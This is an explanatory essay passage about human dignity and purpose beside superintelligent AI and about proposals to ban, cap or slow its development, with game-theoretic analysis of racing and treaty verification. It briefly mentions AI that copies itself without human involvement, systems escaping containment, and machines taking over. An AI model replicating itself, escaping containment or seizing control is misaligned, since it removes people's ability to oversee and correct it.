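The New Atlantis' *Commentary on Bostrom* doubts that posthumans would have dignity. It draws on the philosopher Aurel Kolnai, who thought it undignified to refuse to bear the tension between how things are and how they ought to be. Beings who could remake themselves and their surroundings at will would have little need to bear that tension. Even if Kolnai was right, this would affect only how admirable posthumans were. They could still have the dignity that Kant attributed to every rational being.

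### Is this a retreat?

Critics can object that people who prize these qualities are retreating to whatever machines can't do yet. In 1979 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter guessed that any program able to beat everyone at chess would have general intelligence, and might be bored with chess and prefer to talk about poetry. Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997 without general intelligence, and people stopped treating chess as proof of a deep mind. Language models now write poems, so people may start to think less of poetry too.

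Santoro and Monin (2023) observed a shift of this kind in five studies with 5,111 people. Participants first rated humans as more capable than AI on all 20 attributes they were asked about, but the gap was small for attributes such as using logic or language and large for others, such as having a personality or holding beliefs. According to Stanford GSB, the business school where Monin works, the researchers then gave about 800 people an article about either advances in AI or the remarkable attributes of trees. Those who read about AI rated the distinctively human attributes as more essential to being human than those who read about trees did.

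Someone who keeps adjusting the list this way will have a shorter list after every advance. In an article for SPSP, a society of social psychologists, Santoro and Monin ask whether people will get used to these advances or keep finding new ways to distinguish themselves from machines. Their experiment can't show which will happen, because it recorded reactions to a single article. It also measured what people consider essential to being human, which may differ from what they value most.

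The objection is a good one against anyone who values a quality because machines lack it. People can test whether they do this by imagining that machines have the quality too. A father who learned that machines could love their children would have no reason to think less of his love for his daughter. Kant published his account of dignity about 180 years before the first chatbot, so it can't be a retreat from AI.

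Valuing people for how they differ from machines carries another risk. PsyPost's *Assimilation-induced dehumanization* describes research on whether AI with humanlike emotional abilities could make people seem less human. The proposed explanation is that people group such machines with humans but still see the machines as having less of a mind, which lowers their view of the whole group. The underlying paper, *AI-induced dehumanization*, notes that robots already deliver room service in hotels and care for patients in hospitals. If the explanation is correct, humanlike machines could lead customers to treat human staff worse. Customers who believed that staff mattered regardless of what machines were like would have a reason to keep treating them well.

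### Chess after Deep Blue

Chess is the best-known case of a human activity that survived after machines became better at it than people. Chess.com, the largest chess website, announced in 2025 that it had 200 million members, though many of them rarely play and some people have several accounts. In December 2024 the 18-year-old Gukesh Dommaraju became world champion in front of a large online audience, although a chess program running on a phone could have beaten him.

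Players and spectators want a contest between people, and a machine that plays better moves doesn't provide one. The philosopher Bernard Suits defined playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". By this definition, a player who asks a computer for the next move has stopped playing, because finding the move was the obstacle.

Human chess has lasted partly because tournaments keep machines out. Officials at top tournaments check players with metal detectors. In correspondence chess, where the rules allow computers, nearly all games between the best players now end in draws. Some players have lost motivation even when competing only against other people. Lee Sedol retired from professional Go in 2019, three years after AlphaGo beat him, saying that even if he became number one there was "an entity that cannot be defeated".

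Most work is unlike chess because customers want the result. A patient wants the right diagnosis, and a driver wants a safe bridge. If a machine reliably did these jobs better, few people would pay for a worse diagnosis just because it came from a human doctor. Sport, live music and perhaps some teaching are more like chess, because part of what people want is the other person.

### Purpose when nobody needs your help

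Games are one answer to a larger problem, which Bostrom explores in his 2024 book *Deep Utopia*. He imagines a world where nobody is poor or has to work, and technology can do almost anything that physics allows. He thinks people who expect to fill their time with leisure underestimate the difficulty. If a drug could keep you fit, a machine could put a foreign language into your brain, and a robot could bring up your children better than you could, many leisure activities would seem as unnecessary as work.

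Bostrom argues that pleasure and rich experiences, such as listening to great music, would remain. He says people could still do things for their own sake and set themselves artificial goals, as mountaineers do when they climb without bottled oxygen. Other purposes would come from culture and relationships. If your friend wants you to speak at her wedding, for example, a machine that gives better speeches can't take your place.

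Purposes that come from a friend really wanting something only you can give look the most secure. An artificial goal, such as solving a crossword, may seem hollow in comparison, and might not console a researcher who had hoped to cure cancer.

Free time doesn't supply purpose by itself. In the early 1930s Marie Jahoda, Paul Lazarsfeld and Hans Zeisel studied Marienthal, an Austrian village where the textile factory had closed and most families had no work. People had far more time to read, and the library had stopped charging for loans, but the number of loans fell by about half. The villagers were also poor and didn't know when they would work again. Many pensioners with secure incomes enjoy their freedom, so people in Bostrom's utopia might do much better than the villagers.

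### Valued but poor

People could keep their dignity and purposes and still have little money. Buyers don't pay for things in proportion to how much they matter. Few services matter more to parents than the care of their small children, but the median childcare worker in the United States earned about $15 an hour in 2024, while the median for all workers was nearly $24. Popularity doesn't guarantee high pay either. Kasparov and Anatoly Karpov played their 1990 world championship match for $3 million. The 2024 match had a prize fund of $2.5 million, worth about a third as much after inflation.

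Buyers' preference for human work could support many people if machines made the economy much larger. Suppose total income is 100 units and buyers spend a fifth of it on things they want specifically from people. If machines do everything else, human workers can earn at most 20 units. If the economy then grows tenfold and buyers still spend a fifth this way, workers can earn up to 200 units, twice the original total income. But the owners of machines and land would receive the other 800, and they could outbid everyone else for houses or political influence.

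Those workers would also depend on the owners' tastes, because the owners would do much of the spending. Anyone who accepts Kant's or the Church's account of dignity has a reason to share the income more widely, but the owners could still choose not to.

Being valued also doesn't give anyone a say. Foreign tourists pay Rwanda $1,500 each to spend an hour with mountain gorillas. The money helps protect the gorillas, but they have no say in how the government spends it or where the park's boundaries are.

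## Could humanity decide not to create a more intelligent species?

People can still choose whether to create minds far more intelligent than their own. Machines already surpass people by some measures, so the choice is mostly about how much further to go. Samuel Butler wanted people to destroy every machine. More recent proposals are milder, ranging from permanently giving up some kinds of research to slowing AI development by a year or two.

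### Giving up the technology

Relinquishment means choosing not to develop a technology that people could build. Bill Joy, chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, made the best-known case for it in *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000). He worried about robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology, because their products might copy themselves and small groups might be able to make them without rare materials or large factories. Joy wanted people to limit how far they pursued certain kinds of knowledge. He cited precedents such as the United States' 1969 decision to give up biological weapons.

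Joy traced his unease to a 1998 meeting with the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who became one of his main critics. In *Promise and Peril* (2000), Kurzweil argued that these developments were inevitable and that a broad ban would drive the work underground, where the least responsible people would continue it. He recommended ethical guidelines and oversight instead.

Kurzweil's warning fits genetic engineering better than today's AI. A small laboratory can edit genes, but training a leading AI model takes thousands of specialised chips and a lot of electricity. That makes the most powerful AI easier to give up than Joy feared, at least until people learn to build it with far fewer chips and much less electricity.

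### A ban with conditions

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* proposed prohibiting the development of superintelligence until there was both "strong public buy-in" and "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably".

The statement has gathered more than 71,000 signatures, including 5,000 from a petition by the campaign group Ekō. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed it. Prince Harry, the actor Stephen Fry, and the right-wing commentators Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck also signed, according to BetaKit's *Canadian AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton join global call*.

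Stuart Russell, another signatory, says this isn't "a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" but a proposal to require adequate safety measures (The Decoder's *The AI Pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence*). On his reading, it resembles the rule that a company must show a drug is safe before selling it. But nobody has an agreed test for whether people could control a superintelligence, whereas drug regulators have agreed methods for testing drugs. The statement also leaves open who would decide whether a consensus exists. Leading researchers such as Hinton and Yann LeCun disagree about how serious the danger is, so the prohibition could last a very long time.

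In September 2026, US Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a stricter law. According to their summary of *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, it would ban superintelligence and pause other advanced AI development until a new federal agency had set safety rules. Individuals who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years. Companies could face a "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* defines as forced dissolution. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports that a bill in the United Kingdom also seeks a ban.

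The American bill counts a system as superintelligent if it can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks. Bostrom's definition is much stricter. If a court compared AI with a typical person, it might decide that companies already sell superintelligent systems. The bill would then require the new agency to supervise the destruction of those systems.

The pause would also be broad. Landes reports in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* that it would cover systems trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵.

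### Building only limited systems

People could also keep developing AI but avoid the combination of abilities that would make it a successor. The physicist Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, proposed this in his 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human*. He thinks the danger comes from systems that are highly autonomous, general and intelligent at once. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is extremely good at one task but is neither general nor autonomous. Aguirre would allow such tools and cap the computing used to train any one model at 10²⁷ operations.

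Autonomy is harder to withhold from an AI than generality or intelligence. Once a model is general and intelligent, a programmer can make it more autonomous by repeatedly feeding its results back to it and asking for the next step. Companies have already turned chatbots into agents in roughly this way. A reliable limit would therefore have to restrict the model's generality or intelligence.

Microsoft has proposed a looser limit. In November 2025 Mustafa Suleyman, who leads its AI division, announced that it would pursue "humanist superintelligence", meaning very advanced AI that stays within set limits and serves people. One of his examples was a system that diagnoses illness better than doctors. A machine that surpassed people only in medicine wouldn't be superintelligent by Bostrom's definition. But Microsoft would set its own limits, and it could relax them if a competitor pulled ahead.

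Another approach is to forbid particular AI behaviour. According to eWeek's *200 Experts Demand Global AI Red Lines by 2026*, 200 experts asked governments in September 2025 to agree on international "red lines" by the end of 2026, such as a ban on AI that copies itself without human involvement. This kind of rule could prevent some disasters while leaving developers free to make machines as intelligent as they liked.

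### Slowing down

The mildest proposals come from the AI industry. In July 2026 employees of the leading companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, which over 1,300 people had signed by November, according to Townhall's *Don't Pace the Frontier. Point It at Cancer* (2026). The signatories asked the US government to support international work on ways to slow automated AI development, but didn't commit their companies to slowing down. Rambler, a Russian news site, reports that OpenAI's chief scientist and several of Anthropic's founders signed.

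Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for an actual slowdown in September. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writes that not building AI would deprive humanity of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian states, but that building it too fast would be reckless. He thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if companies used it to make their models safer. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* sets out his plan:

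1. Companies give independent evaluators permanent access similar to an employee's, so that outsiders can check whether they follow their own safety rules.
2. Companies in democracies agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed to the first step, and Sam Altman said that OpenAI would do the same. Elon Musk also endorsed the plan. However, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, he thought research was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new abilities from the public. In that case, machines would become more intelligent than people just as soon, but fewer people would be able to use them.

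Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that the commercial race is dangerous but questions whether the industry should police itself. He points out that Anthropic is winning that race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A company in the lead would benefit from a slowdown that froze everyone's position. Amodei may still be right about the danger, but this conflict of interest is a good reason to let someone else set the pace. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, partly answers the objection by proposing principles for legislation.

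### How governments have answered

On 13 October, about 400 scientists from 34 countries, including Hinton and Bengio, asked for an international body to oversee AI systems capable of hacking. The body would set standards for containing these systems and keep a register of serious security incidents, according to CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*. The scientists argue that voluntary commitments aren't enough, and they also want developers to keep the most advanced models disconnected from outside networks at first. Their plan would make AI systems less likely to escape, but it wouldn't limit how intelligent they could become.

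Governments have so far preferred milder measures. Days before the letter appeared, the European Union's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, said the EU's existing AI Act was enough to deal with rogue AI. In the United States, President Trump created a voluntary process in June for developers to show the government their models before release, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. In September, six companies signed a White House safety accord that has no formal means of enforcement.

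Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in November that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The agreement doesn't appear in any written statement from the talks. Trump said the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence, but added that "we have to be careful".

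Pressure for stronger action has continued. On 22 November Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, urged the industry to question the assumption that superintelligence is inevitable. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* quotes him as saying "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Representative Yassamin Ansari responded by calling for a ban. According to Landes, Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November. This could help the Sanders and Casar bill, but its supporters would have to reintroduce it if it doesn't pass before the new Congress meets in January. If Trump vetoed it, they would need two-thirds of both chambers to override him.

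### Why holding back is hard

Two rivals can both race even though both would prefer that neither did. Suppose that countries A and B each choose whether to hold back or race to build more intelligent machines. The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's:

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B holds back, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. Racing is better for A whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both therefore race and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by both holding back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

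The table leaves out the possibility that racing is dangerous for everyone. Suppose that any race, even by one country, costs both of them a further L. If L is 2, the payoffs become:

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | −2, 2 |
| **A races** | 2, −2 | −1, −1 |

If B holds back, A now does better by holding back too, which gets it 3, than by racing, which gets it 2. This is true whenever L is greater than 1. But if B races, A still loses less by racing. There are now two stable outcomes, one where both countries hold back and one where both race, because in each case neither country gains by changing its choice alone. Which one occurs depends on what each country expects the other to do.

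We can work out how much trust A needs. If A thinks that B will hold back with probability p, A's average payoffs are

- holding back: 3p − L(1 − p)
- racing: (4 − L)p + (1 − L)(1 − p).

Holding back is better for A when p, its confidence that B will also hold back, is greater than 1/L. L is higher the more dangerous A thinks the race is. A needs to be more than 50% confident in B if L is 2, but only more than 20% confident if L is 5. So the more dangerous people think the race is, the less trust they need in each other to hold back.

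Trust isn't enough if the two sides disagree about the danger. Suppose a catastrophe would mean a loss of 20 for each country. For a country that thinks racing has a 10% chance of causing one, L is 2. For a country that puts the chance at 1%, L is only 0.2, and it will race even if it is certain that its rival has stopped. Persuading governments that the danger is real could therefore matter as much as negotiating with them.

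The more developers there are, the less likely it is that all of them will hold back. If a country faced five rivals, and each independently had a 90% chance of holding back, the chance that all five did so would be 59%.

The game also assumes that both sides benefit equally from holding back. Amodei wants democracies to keep as large a lead over autocracies as possible, partly because a lead would give them room to slow down (TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development*). If holding back together left China far behind, with a payoff of 1 rather than 3, China would prefer it to racing alone only if L were greater than 3. Consistent with this, the state-run *Global Times* called the plan an attempt to "exclude China from the global AI governance system" (quoted in Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*).

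### Checking that the other side has stopped

Verification would reduce what a country could expect to gain by cheating. In the first table, a country that secretly races gets 4. If inspectors catch it with probability q, early enough for its rival to start racing too, it gets 1 when caught, and its average payoff falls to 4 − 3q. This is less than 3 if q is greater than one-third, so inspectors could deter cheating without catching every cheat, as long as they caught enough of them early.

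Chips are the obvious thing to inspect, because only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, sells the machines that print the most advanced ones. Governments could register each chip when it leaves the factory and require its owner to account for it. Inspectors or tamper-proof devices would then check what large data centres were doing.

A lower limit is harder to enforce because it takes fewer chips to reach. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and training might achieve 40% of that. At that rate, 100,000 of these chips would take about nine and a half months to reach Aguirre's cap of 10²⁷ operations. They would use more than 100 megawatts, which is hard to hide. But a thousand chips could reach the American bill's threshold of 10²⁵ in the same time, using little more than a megawatt. Satellites would be unlikely to pick out the building that housed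 them, so inspectors would need to know where the chips were.

Any fixed limit on computing would also become weaker over time. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the computing needed to train a language model to a given standard had halved about every eight months. If that continued for four years, about 16 chips could do the work that took a thousand at the start. A treaty would have to lower its limits regularly, and by then it might cover computers that many universities own.

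Inspectors would also have to distinguish training a new model from running an existing one for customers, since both use the same chips, and do so without learning military or commercial secrets. Amodei's embedded evaluators could help, because they would see a company's code and plans and could hear from employees who suspected cheating. But they could work only where a company or government let them in.

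States have violated treaties on a large scale when nobody was checking. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspection system. The Soviet Union joined it and then secretly expanded its biological weapons programme, which eventually employed tens of thousands of people.

### Technologies that people have held back

People have restrained themselves before, with mixed results. The closest parallel to the *Statement on Superintelligence* is a declaration on heritable genome editing. At a summit in Washington in 2015, scientists declared that it would be irresponsible to start a pregnancy with edited embryos until researchers had settled the safety questions and society broadly agreed. He Jiankui did so anyway, and although several foreign scientists knew of his plans beforehand, none warned the public.

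A Chinese court sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison in 2019, and nobody is known to have repeated his experiment since. Françoise Baylis and colleagues found in 2020 that 75 countries prohibited heritable editing, a few of them with exceptions, and that none explicitly permitted it. These laws also obstruct one biological route to a more intelligent species. But startups are now researching embryo editing, so the restraint may not last.

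Restraint on human cloning has held better. Scientists in Scotland announced the birth of Dolly the sheep in 1997, and Chinese scientists announced two cloned monkeys in 2018. A company linked to a religious sect claimed in 2002 to have cloned a baby but never produced evidence. The United Nations' 2005 declaration against human cloning isn't binding, so the restraint has come mostly from national laws and professional disapproval. Few people want a clone, which has also helped. Dolly was the only success from 277 attempts, and parents have much safer ways to have a child.

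Nuclear testing is one guide to how rivals behave when the stakes are high. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They left out underground tests, partly because they couldn't agree on inspections to distinguish small explosions from earthquakes. All three continued testing underground. France and China didn't sign, and China tested in the atmosphere until 1980.

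More than 2,000 nuclear tests took place before 1996, when countries signed a treaty to ban all such tests. The treaty has never come into force, because several states whose ratification it requires, including the United States and China, haven't ratified it. Even so, only India, Pakistan and North Korea are known to have tested between the signing and the end of 2025. A worldwide network of sensors detected even North Korea's first test, an explosion of less than a kiloton in 2006.

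In each of these cases the forbidden result, whether a baby or an explosion, was fairly easy to recognise. But AI improves gradually, so a model that crosses a dangerous threshold may look much like the previous one. The rewards for breaking the rules are also far greater than for cloning. According to Karpf, Anthropic has spoken of a potential market worth $30 trillion. The test ban shows that rivals can limit a valuable technology when they can detect cheating, but those rivals kept their weapons. A similar agreement on AI might stop the riskiest training and still leave countries with very powerful machines.

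### What the public wants

Most Americans want AI to develop more slowly. In an AP-NORC poll of US adults, 64% said AI was developing "too fast", 27% "about right" and 8% "too slow", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (8 October 2026). About eight in ten thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Slightly fewer than half thought the same about competing with China, Trump's main reason for not slowing down.

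Public support for stopping AI development depends on which kind of AI the question covers. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reports that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it, based on a YouGov survey of 2,051 US adults on 16–18 September 2026. In autumn 2025, the Future of Life Institute asked 2,000 US adults specifically about superhuman AI. thezvi's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* reports that 64% supported the institute's position and 5% supported the status quo. The 64% included people who wanted developers to wait until such AI was proven safe and people who never wanted it. The institute campaigns for a prohibition, so its wording deserves some caution. Still, the two results are compatible, because someone can want better AI tools and oppose building a superintelligence.

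These polls cover only one country and give little evidence of how much people would give up to slow AI development. A person who calls it "too fast" might change their mind if slowing it meant waiting longer for a medicine they needed. People also vote against AI for reasons other than superintelligence. According to Landes, voters passed about 33 local measures restricting data centres in November, mostly because they worried about electricity bills, noise and strain on infrastructure.

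### The case for going ahead

Holding back could mean more people die of diseases that AI would have cured. Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. About ten million people die of cancer each year, or roughly 0.12% of everyone alive. If delaying superintelligence by a year also delayed a complete cure for cancer by a year, the delay would still save more lives than it lost, on average, as long as it lowered the chance of human extinction by more than 0.12 percentage points. If superintelligence would prevent deaths from every cause, the threshold would be about 0.75 points.

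Anyone who accepts Hinton's 10% to 20% estimate of the danger could easily think a year's delay worthwhile if people used the time to make AI safer. But if a less careful rival used the year to catch up, the delay would lead to deaths and achieve nothing.

People would also forgo wealth. An economy that grew by 10% a year would be almost twice as large after ten years as one that grew by 3%. The extra wealth would matter most to people who are now poor, if they received a share.

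These losses are smaller if cures don't require a superintelligence. AlphaFold already helps researchers study diseases, and it has no goals of its own. Despite its title, Townhall's article proposes something similar to restraint. Under its proposal, AI companies would stop racing to build machines that improve themselves, and would spend at least 75% of their computing power on serving businesses, researchers and the public. A cure for cancer before Trump leaves office in January 2029, which the article calls "very doable", is unlikely, since trials of a new drug usually take years.

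Enforcing a ban could be dangerous too. An authority that could inspect every data centre and decide who may use advanced chips would have enormous power. A government that exempted its own military could use the ban to become the only one still developing superintelligence. But the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear sites in many countries without ruling them, and a company or state that controlled the first superintelligence might have far more power than any inspector.

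Others doubt that the danger justifies a permanent ban. LeCun didn't sign the October letter, and he has argued that the recent security incidents mainly reflect engineering failures rather than a threat to human existence. If he is right, a permanent ban would sacrifice a great deal for very little added safety. It would still be reasonable to stop while engineers fixed the failures. The Boeing 737 MAX didn't threaten human existence either, but US regulators grounded it for 20 months after two crashes.

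The most direct argument against holding back is I. J. Good's 1965 claim that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine soon. Such a machine might prevent a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic. Suppose these dangers have a 0.1% chance of destroying humanity each year, and only a superintelligence could remove them. Waiting ten years to make the machine safer would add a risk of about 1%, which might be worth accepting, but giving it up for a thousand years would add about 63%. Good's argument is therefore much stronger against Joy's relinquishment than against Amodei's slowdown.

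I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that "the survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultra-intelligent machine", but he later abandoned this view. James Barrat's *Our Final Invention* (2013) quotes notes that Good wrote about himself in 1998, in which he suspected that "survival" should be "extinction". He thought international competition would make it impossible to prevent the machines from taking over.
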